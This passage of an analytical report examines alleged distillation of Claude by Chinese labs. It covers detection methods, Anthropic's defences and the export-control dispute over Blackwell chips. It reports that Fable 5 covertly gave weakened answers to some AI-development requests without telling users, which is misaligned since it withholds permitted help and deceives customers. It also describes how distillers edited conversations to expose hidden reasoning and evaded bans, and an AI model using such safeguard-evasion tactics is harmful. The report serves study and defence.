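American models also misidentify themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini called itself Claude Instant, an old Anthropic model, in one of about 320 trials across four reasoning models. Nobody concluded from this that OpenAI had distilled Claude. The model may have picked up the name from text on the web, as DeepSeek's V3 may have done with ChatGPT.

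A developer can also remove this sign of distillation. Krishna and Jain found that the rate fell from 61 percent in Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent in K2.6. They suspect that Moonshot had trained the newer model more firmly in its own identity. If so, the drop does not indicate whether Moonshot had stopped distilling.

#### Writing style

A student model may also pick up its teacher's style. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words and phrases did not reliably identify a model's teacher, but that students imitated their teachers' grammatical patterns.

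Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked leading models to identify which developer's model wrote each text. The three most accurate, two from Anthropic and one from Google, were right at least 97 percent of the time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35 percent of the time for texts from the other eight developers.

All three judges attributed at least 89 percent of Kimi K3's texts to Claude and identified Claude's dry wit in them, which is consistent with Anthropic's later accusations against Moonshot. But the most accurate judge, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly attributed 93 percent of the texts by the February model, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot. That does not clear Moonshot, because a model could learn programming from Claude without learning to write stories like it.

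The judges also tend to name a famous company when they don't recognise a text. Two of them attributed about nine in ten texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, although they found far fewer of Claude's habits in those texts than in K3's. The judges mostly attributed texts by MiniMax's M3 to GPT, even though MiniMax had made the most requests to Claude of the three companies in Anthropic's February count.

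#### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The most direct test comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They take answers from several possible teachers and measure how surprising each answer is to the suspected student. The measure is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, the same quantity that fine-tuning reduces. They then subtract this from the surprise of an earlier version of the same model:

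score = surprise to the earlier version − surprise to the student

For instance, Claude's answers might score 1.6 with the earlier version and 1.1 with the student, a fall of 0.5. If GPT's answers fell only from 1.4 to 1.2, Claude would be the more likely teacher. The student's scores alone would be misleading, because some teachers' answers are easy for every model to predict.

Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 small models themselves and identified the right teacher every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. They also used the test to identify DeepSeek's R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly released models.

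It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher. When the true teacher was among the candidates, the test detected distillation in 13 of the 19 models. The researchers then removed the true teacher, so any positive result would be false. The test wrongly flagged no models when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but five of the 19 when they had not. Nobody has published a threshold for Claude, so the higher error rate is more relevant here.

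The test also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the test never identified R1. Outsiders cannot see Claude's full reasoning, but Anthropic can, so it could download Kimi K2.5 and run the test itself, using K2 as the earlier version. The result would still be uncertain if K2 had also been trained on Claude's outputs, or if Moonshot had used several teachers, a case the researchers did not test.

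The researchers did not test Kimi or MiniMax's models either. They examined DeepSeek's R1 and found signs that it might have learned from OpenAI's o1 or a model from Alibaba, but called this finding preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work.

#### Pooling many answers

Detecting distillation from a finished model has the same statistical problem as detecting it from prompts. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), single examples barely distinguished distilled models from independent ones, but combining the evidence from many examples separated the two groups perfectly. The main experiment used one small teacher and one small student, so the method may work less well on a model the size of Kimi that has learned from many sources.

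A watermark would allow a more reliable test. The teacher model's owner uses a secret key to slightly bias the model's choice of words, and a student trained on enough of its answers picks up the same bias. The owner can then set the rate of false accusations in advance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on models that had not learned from the watermarked teacher and found that the actual rates matched the intended ones. But the owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers, and in February Anthropic did not mention having one.

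## Anthropic's defences and the campaigns that followed

In its February post, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise distillation, was sharing technical indicators with other companies and the authorities, and had tightened its checks on some types of account. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. By September it had added several more defences and had counted far more distillation than before.

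### The February defences

A classifier can block a request before Claude answers it, which leaves the distiller with nothing to train on. But it may also block honest customers whose work resembles distillation. For example, a university group that asks Claude the same question 10,000 times to measure its reliability could look very much like a company building a training set.

Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive for honest users when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If a classifier flags a request to Fable as distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. An honest user can keep working with a somewhat worse answer, while a distiller gets training data from a weaker model. Anthropic does the same for requests about hacking and biology. In its early data, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no such switch.

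Anthropic also began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through cloud platforms, because some attacks can only be detected by looking across many requests. A law firm that doesn't want copies of its documents kept would have to use a different model.

Sharing indicators makes it harder for a banned distiller to move to another seller. If Anthropic links a server to a distiller, a cloud platform can look for that server among its own customers. But an honest customer who uses the same server could then come under suspicion at several companies.

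The stricter checks on education, security research and startup accounts cut off one source of cheap access, but they also meant more paperwork for real students and founders. They did not address stolen cards and keys.

### What Anthropic added by September

#### Summarised reasoning

Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds. For the list function described earlier, a summary might include Claude's decision to remove duplicates before sorting, but leave out the mistake that led to it. A student model trained on the summary would learn less about how to solve such problems.

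Honest users lose information too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summaries can introduce false statements and obscure important steps. A programmer who wants to know why Claude deleted a test, for example, has less information to work from.

According to Anthropic, several companies still found ways to obtain full reasoning traces. One of them made more than 12,000 requests to see what would work. Most failed, but the company used the successful approaches in a larger campaign.

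#### Limits on editing a conversation

Claude's API returns the full reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer cannot read the block, but their software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers had been editing the earlier conversation to make Claude reveal what was in the block.

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic introduced a check that makes the API return an error if anything before a thinking block has been changed. The check first applied only to accounts opened from 31 August, where Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says distillation-related abuse was most concentrated, so any older accounts that resellers held were exempt. On the later Fable 5.2, it applies to every API account. Fable 5.2 and some other recent models also accept a thinking block only from the account that produced it, or a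 linked one, so a distiller cannot easily move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban.

Many legitimate programs also edit earlier messages. Some shorten long conversations to save money, and others add or remove tools partway through a job. Anthropic offers replacements for these functions, but developers have to change their code to use them. Developers can instead let the API discard the affected reasoning, but Claude may then need many more tokens to finish the job. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation also tells developers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation to remove every thinking block after that point.

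#### Identity checks

Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Its *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check, though users can try several times and appeal.

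Checking identity documents makes it harder to maintain thousands of throwaway accounts. The check shows who opened an account, but it doesn't show whose requests pass through it. It also excludes some honest people, because Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards or digital driving licences.

#### Bans on whole organisations

Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind proxy accounts and then acts against all of that organisation's accounts together, instead of banning them one at a time. This should make it harder to replace banned accounts, but if Anthropic identifies the wrong organisation, an entire company could lose access. Waiting to identify the organisation may also give a distiller more time to collect answers.

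The results so far are mixed. Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. In a separate case in May, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

### Answers that are hard to learn from

Researchers have also tried to produce text that people can use but that makes poor training data. An early method, *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), makes the teacher favour plausible tokens that should make a student worse. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the method reduces the student's accuracy by about 40 percent when the teacher's own accuracy falls by 20 percent. Another method, DOGe, preserved the teacher's ability, but *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that DOGe reduced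 the student's performance by only 4.4 percent.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, describe a newer method, CALA. They leave the teacher unchanged and train a small add-on, an adapter, that corrects the score the teacher gives each possible next token:

new score = original score + δ × correction

Suppose the next word in a solution could be "divide" or "halve", which both read well and have scores of 2.0 and 1.3. If the teacher chose between only these two, it would write "divide" about two times in three. If the corrections are −0.5 and +0.5 and δ is 1, the scores become 1.5 and 1.8, and the teacher writes "halve" 57 percent of the time. Setting δ to 0 restores the original teacher, and values between 0 and 1 give weaker protection.

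The researchers don't know which model a distiller would train, so they use a small proxy student in its place to find useful corrections. At each training step, they measure how well the proxy predicts the teacher's text, then temporarily adjust its parameters to make its predictions slightly worse. The adapter learns to shift the teacher's probabilities towards the words that this worsened proxy rates as more likely, especially where the proxy's predictions are uncertain. A student that imitates the teacher then picks up some of the worsened proxy's tendencies.

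The adapter also has to keep the teacher useful, which often pulls in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore recalculate the weight on the anti-distillation goal, λ, at every step. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is:

λ = max(0, κ − (u · a) / |a|²)

Here u is the change to the adapter that would best preserve usefulness, a is the change that would best hinder distillation, and κ is a fixed number. If κ and |a|² are both 1, λ is 0.5 when the two changes partly agree (u · a = 0.5) and 1.5 when they conflict (u · a = −0.5). The larger λ prevents the effort to keep the text readable from cancelling out the protection.

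Dao and colleagues tested CALA on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a teacher model with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. They also tested a simple countermeasure: the distiller discards the 20% of the teacher's solutions that look most unusual.

| Setting | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.7% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
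| Second | 83.5% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Third | 79.2% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| Strongest | 65.1% | 34.2% | 44.6% |

The mildest setting looks the most attractive. At that setting, the student scored 5.5 points lower than it did with antidistillation sampling, for the same teacher accuracy. Going from the mildest to the strongest setting lowers the teacher's score by 24.6 points and the student's by 21.3, or by only 11.8 if the distiller filters the data. A company that strengthened the protection would hurt its own customers more than the distiller, at least in percentage points.

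CALA also made the teacher take 22 percent longer to produce a batch of answers, while antidistillation sampling more than tripled the time. The researchers checked 50 of CALA's solutions, by hand or with other reviewers' help, and found strictly valid reasoning in 36.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, seem to avoid the trade-off. They had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning. On two maths tests, this pushed the student's accuracy below 20 percent and improved the teacher's accuracy. But the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters, compared with the teacher's 7 billion, and it corrected the teacher's mistakes. Anthropic could not count on another model to correct its best Claude model.

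These experiments involved small models and supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this stage easily undoes such protection. The methods also protect the model's reasoning, most of which Anthropic already hides. They would do little to make a yes-or-no grade, or code that passes its tests, less useful for training.

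### Altering answers for suspected distillers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A distiller may not notice the altered answers and might train on them for weeks, whereas a banned company knows at once that it needs new accounts. But the agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting this kind of countermeasure.

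Honest users might be less able to notice altered answers. On a busy service, most flagged requests can be false alarms even when the classifier is good. If Anthropic blocks a customer's request, the customer knows and can complain, but a customer who receives subtly altered code may put it into a product, and an engineer may rely on an altered calculation. Other customers of a reseller that a distiller uses could also receive altered answers.

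Anthropic's customers had already objected to hidden interference. Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips and the systems used for training, according to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). It was aimed at AI development generally, not at distillation, but the same objection applies to hidden defences against distillation.

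Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day on a service that receives 100 million. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers were furious, including people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

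Visible restrictions also have drawbacks. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower. It told Goldman that users might see more false alarms after the change. A larger number of honest users may therefore get a weaker answer, but they will know when it happens.

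Anthropic published its own threat report two days after the agencies' advisory. Its list of defences includes blocking requests and banning accounts, but not secretly altering answers.

### The campaigns Anthropic counted next

On 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a similar campaign in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind against Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The campaign used about as many accounts as the three reported in February combined, and made 1.7 times as many exchanges.

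The September report contained much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of September count | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
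| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Adding the June figure for Alibaba could count some exchanges twice, because the two periods overlap.

Alibaba's average in the June letter was 640,000 exchanges a day. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come after 5 June, at an average of almost 2.2 million a day. So either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude after Anthropic found the campaign, or Anthropic had missed much of the traffic in June.

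### Whether the defences worked

The counts do not show how much distillation increased, because Anthropic can only count the exchanges it detects. If the companies made 10 million exchanges every month, and Anthropic detected 20 percent of them in winter and 80 percent in summer, its monthly count would rise from 2 million to 8 million. The defences would seem to be failing, although detection had improved and distillation had not increased.

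Moonshot's February total is also hard to compare with its summer figure because Anthropic gave no dates for the earlier one. If Moonshot made those 3.4 million exchanges in two weeks, it averaged about 243,000 a day, almost the same as in the summer. If it took six months, the daily rate has since risen more than thirteenfold.

DeepSeek's increase is harder to explain in this way. Its daily average in July was more than five times its entire February total, so the length of the earlier period makes no difference. Either DeepSeek used Claude much more than before, or Anthropic had missed most of DeepSeek's traffic in February.

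The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a company gained. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Anthropic did not say whether its totals include requests it blocked.

The defences in place by the summer did not keep the companies out. Alibaba alone reached almost 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, through more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train three generations of Qwen models. The companies might have taken more without the defences, but nobody can measure that from the published figures.

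Anthropic's defences show some signs of success. Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills, and Anthropic reported no other attempts on Fable. But Fable was also unavailable for part of the summer, because restrictions the Commerce Department imposed three days after its release led Anthropic to switch it off worldwide. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. Withholding a model is evidently effective, but it also denies access to nearly all honest users.

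The limits on editing conversations began a month after the last campaign period ended, so these figures do not measure their effect. The limits also do not cover Opus 4.6, 4.7 or 4.8, the models that Anthropic says Alibaba and Zhipu targeted. Anthropic does not appear to have published comparable totals for the months since July, so as of early December 2026 there is no good evidence of how well its newest defences work.

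### Customers who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, so the customers did not know they were using Claude. The almost 300,000 Moonshot requests mentioned earlier were of this kind. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to extract reasoning for training.

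DeepSeek allegedly did something similar to selected customers who used its models through outside programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi's customers did receive answers from Xiaomi's models, but the company later replayed their saved conversations through Claude to make training data.

This gives a distiller realistic questions as well as good answers. It could also make the distiller's product look better than it is. A business that tested Kimi on its own code and liked the results may have been testing Claude, and could get worse answers when the forwarding stopped.

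The larger problem for customers is confidentiality. A company that asks Kimi to summarise a contract has agreed to let Moonshot see it, but under this arrangement a proxy service and Anthropic receive it too. The proxy operator can keep a copy, and Moonshot may put the conversation into its training data. If the contract contains a password, the company has no reason to change the password, because it doesn't know that anyone else has seen it. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about this.

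Anthropic said a user it thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military had asked Kimi to analyse footage of one person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. It also said someone working with data from a Russian defence agency had exposed live database credentials through DeepSeek. These users may have chosen a Chinese model partly to keep their data away from American companies, but the data reached Anthropic, which investigates suspicious traffic and shares some of its findings with the authorities.

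Ordinary customers were also affected. Across the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi traffic, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the requests came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was exposed in Xiaomi's case.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeats the allegation against Moonshot but offers no independent confirmation. Anthropic can see the requests that reach Claude but cannot directly see what appears on a Kimi customer's screen. Moonshot might, for example, have sent copies of requests to Claude for comparison while showing customers Kimi's answers. Longer conversations could settle this, because a customer's next message would respond to the answer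 they had seen. Anthropic has not published such conversations or explained how it ruled out this possibility.

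## Export controls and the claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

Anthropic's defence of export controls in its February post had four steps:

1. Observers wrongly take the Chinese companies' rapid progress as evidence that the controls do not work.
2. That progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models.
3. Extracting capabilities on a large scale requires advanced chips.
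4. Restricting chips therefore limits both how much the companies can train by themselves and how much they can distil.

On the same day, an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. Both accusations became part of an existing argument over chip sales.

### The dispute over chip sales

In February 2026 Blackwell was Nvidia's most advanced generation of AI chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested in August 2025 that Nvidia might sell a scaled-down Blackwell in China, but later changed his mind. In December he allowed sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that the US government would take 25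 percent of the sales. When Anthropic published its post, the conditions attached to the approvals were still holding up shipments.

Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks at the White House argued that China would put less effort into helping Huawei and others catch up if it had American chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had also argued that earlier controls had failed to stop China's AI progress and had only hurt American leadership. Anthropic's argument was meant to answer this view.

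Anthropic did not mention the H200 in its post, but wrote that it had consistently supported export controls. Anthropic and Nvidia had quarrelled publicly over the controls in 2025. Fortune reported that Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", and that Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. Both companies had money at stake, since looser controls would open a large market to Nvidia and give Anthropic's competitors more computing power.

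### Whether distillation needs advanced chips

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of the progress that critics of the controls cite, and engineering may explain it without distillation or smuggling. John Moolenaar, the House committee chair, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in January 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get more out of the H800, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In its own records, Nvidia credited "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar was criticizing Nvidia, but his account also suggests that clever engineering can make up for some of the missing chips, which Anthropic played down in its post.

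The claim that extraction needs advanced chips is the weakest part of Anthropic's argument. Claude runs on servers operated by Anthropic or a cloud platform, so a company can collect millions of its answers with ordinary computers. The company needs advanced chips to train on those answers, but only briefly.

Training a model is commonly estimated to take six operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V4* paper, so pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 414 billion tokens, the highest estimate given earlier for all three companies' exchanges with Claude, would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or 1.3 percent as many. A cluster that needed 75 days for the pre-training could do the fine-tuning in about a day.

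Chinese chips may be good enough for post-training. A group including Huawei says it post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on a cluster of at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The claim comes from the Shenzhen city government, which has an interest in promoting a local company. If it is correct, a ban on Nvidia's chips would not stop a company from fine-tuning a large model on Claude's answers.

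Anthropic's claim is more convincing if it also covers the student model's training before distillation and the reinforcement learning afterward. Epoch AI found that developers had used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models it examined from 2017 to 2024. Fewer chips would therefore limit what a company can do with Claude's answers much more than how many it can collect. This fits Anthropic's later counts, which grew elevenfold while the Blackwell ban stayed in force, though better detection may explain some of the growth.

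On the opposite reading, distillation helps a company progress despite the controls. Anthropic accepted part of this when it wrote that distillation attacks "undermine" the controls. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips to reach a certain level without distillation and 4,000 with it. Controls that limit it to 5,000 chips would stop it only if it could not distill. An opponent of the controls could reasonably say that they cost Nvidia the same sales as before but now delay China less.

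A supporter could answer that the government should cut the supply to 3,000. Distillation also makes each chip more useful to the company, so 1,000 smuggled or licensed chips would help it more than before. Both arguments follow from the same numbers, so distillation does not show whether the controls do more good than harm. Anthropic's argument does support the narrower point that a strong Chinese model does not by itself prove the controls have failed.

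Chip shortages at DeepSeek are better evidence that the controls have an effect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. In reporting translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the Chinese journalist Zhou Xinyu said V4 was late partly because DeepSeek had been moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. One of Zhou's sources described a serious training failure in mid-2025, when the company was adapting to different chips.

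### The Blackwell claim

The claim about DeepSeek's chips was older than Anthropic's post. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. They said the chips had first gone to data centres in countries that are allowed to buy them, and that smugglers had then taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

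DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme, which it said "seems far-fetched", but would investigate any credible tip, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*. Large-scale smuggling was at least possible, since American prosecutors had recently exposed the smuggling of more than $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

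The official who spoke to Reuters on 23 February, an unnamed senior member of the Trump administration, said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The US government also believed that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

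Nvidia declined to comment this time, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposed "expansive use of export controls" and the politicisation of trade and technology. The embassy neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had the chips.

Reuters described the statement as the US government's confirmation of the smuggling report. That description is too strong, because the official showed no documents, photographs or serial numbers, and may have been relying on some of the same sources as The Information. The official's prediction that DeepSeek would hide signs of the Blackwells also made the claim harder to disprove, because if researchers found none in the finished model, the official could say DeepSeek had removed them.

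Both sides of the chip dispute could use the claim. McGuire told Reuters it showed "why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous", since companies that broke the export rules could not be trusted to keep H200s away from the Chinese military. Saif Khan, another former National Security Council official, said the reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short of chips China was, and that H200s would be "a lifeline". But an opponent of the controls could point out that DeepSeek had apparently obtained the best chips anyway.

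### What DeepSeek trained V4 on

The official had expected the new model within about a week. DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on 24 April 2026, in a large version (V4-Pro) and a smaller one (V4-Flash).

Reports at the time disagreed about which chips DeepSeek had used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reported only that Huawei said its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. McGuire noticed that DeepSeek had named its training chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 paper. *DeepSeek-V4* reports testing a technique for running the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but does not specify which generation of Nvidia chip.

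In late February, DeepSeek had also declined to give Nvidia and AMD an early copy of V4, Virginia Business reported. Chip makers use early copies to help a finished model run well on their products, so withholding one is weak evidence that DeepSeek was hiding how it trained V4.

#### Traces in the weights

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence drawn from the weights of open-weight models in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

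Before training starts, a developer's program fills a model with random numbers. The many cores of a chip share this work, so the arrangement of the numbers depends partly on how many cores there are, just as dealing the same shuffled pack of cards to five players instead of four produces different hands. Training then changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting settings and chip layouts for any that reproduced those traces.

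V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four are Blackwell chips. The older V3 matched Hopper, as expected, because DeepSeek had disclosed using H800s, which are Hopper chips.

With so many combinations, some will match by chance. DePue expected the best chance match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. He found six Chinese models that matched Blackwell, including both versions of V4, and the strongest match for each was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. He found one possible alternative explanation, specially configured AMD hardware, which the US also restricts, but he ruled it out for V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for V4-Pro.

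This is much better evidence than the official's statement, because other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the test. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American chips, it missed this one. DePue used to work for a company that has accused DeepSeek of distillation, but that matters less because others can check the result.

The traces come from the chip that created the starting numbers, so DeepSeek could have done some or all of the training on other chips. Huawei's statement about V4-Flash could therefore also be true. DePue estimates that DeepSeek would have needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro if it also trained them on Blackwells. The combined total fits The Information's "several thousand", but the uncertainty is large, with a full range of 750 to 6,000 for V4-Pro alone.

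The weights also do not show where the chips were. An investor explained to China Money Network that a Chinese company can rent Blackwells in a Malaysian data centre and use them from Shenzhen, and that the data centre's owner may have complied fully with the export rules. For this reason, Сизов (2026) notes in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* that DePue's findings do not necessarily mean anyone broke the law. DeepSeek very probably used Blackwells, but nobody has published comparable evidence that they were in Inner Mongolia or that anyone smuggled them there.

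### Investigations

In July 2026 a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, confirmed that it was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. According to The Information, the Commerce Department could respond by adding a company to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The department does not appear to have published any finding about DeepSeek's chips by early December.

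This does not clear DeepSeek. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes insiders as saying that Nvidia chip-smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce". The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book" in the best-known case, which concerns the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. That case has led to no public charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

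Other evidence makes smuggling to DeepSeek more plausible without showing that it happened. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. In November, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a Chinese data centre had a rack of GB300s, one of the two chips that match V4-Pro. But such a rack holds 72 chips, far fewer than DePue thinks DeepSeek needed, and the report does not connect the site to DeepSeek.

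### How the two accusations became one

American politicians had linked the two accusations before Anthropic published anything. In his January letter, Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek both stole intellectual property from American AI companies and ran on restricted Nvidia chips (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The official who spoke to Reuters in February also made both accusations, saying that the Blackwell-trained model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using both Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

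Michael Horowitz, writing in the same Council on Foreign Relations article as McGuire, said DeepSeek had probably trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. He also attributed more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, but those were Anthropic's totals for all three companies. DeepSeek accounted for about one percent of the exchanges.

The accusations need separate evidence because DeepSeek could have trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells without sending Claude any requests, or distilled Claude using chips it had bought legally. Anthropic's logs may show who asked Claude for what, but they contain no record of the chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DePue's method identifies a chip but does not show whether the training text came from Claude. To prove smuggling, investigators would need evidence such as shipping records, serial numbers or an inspection of the data centre.

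DePue's results also suggest that the two practices are not closely linked. The newest Alibaba models he could read matched Hopper, although Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other company. Moonshot's models matched Hopper up to K2.5, and MiniMax's up to M2.7. The models that Anthropic's February accusation most plausibly concerned therefore showed no sign of Blackwells, so Blackwells are unlikely to explain the progress Anthropic described.

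### Chips or distillation as the explanation

For DeepSeek, the answer depends on the model. Blackwells cannot explain V3 and R1, the models that first made people doubt the controls, because DeepSeek used H800s for both. Distillation of OpenAI's models might explain part of R1's success, but OpenAI has not published a count of exchanges, which would help in estimating how much.

Thousands of advanced chips are a better-supported explanation for V4's ability than distillation. DePue's estimates imply a cluster large enough to pre-train a model of that size, while the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were either too few to contribute much or came after V4's release. DeepSeek could have used both, but the more the chips contributed, the less of V4's ability is left for distillation to explain.

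If the Blackwells were the main reason for V4's strength, Anthropic was wrong to emphasize extraction so much, but right that Chinese progress still depended on American technology. Its case for controls would then become a case for better enforcement. McGuire, who argues for better enforcement, says V4 shows that the controls are working, since the American lead is still about seven months, and that closing the loopholes could extend the lead to years.

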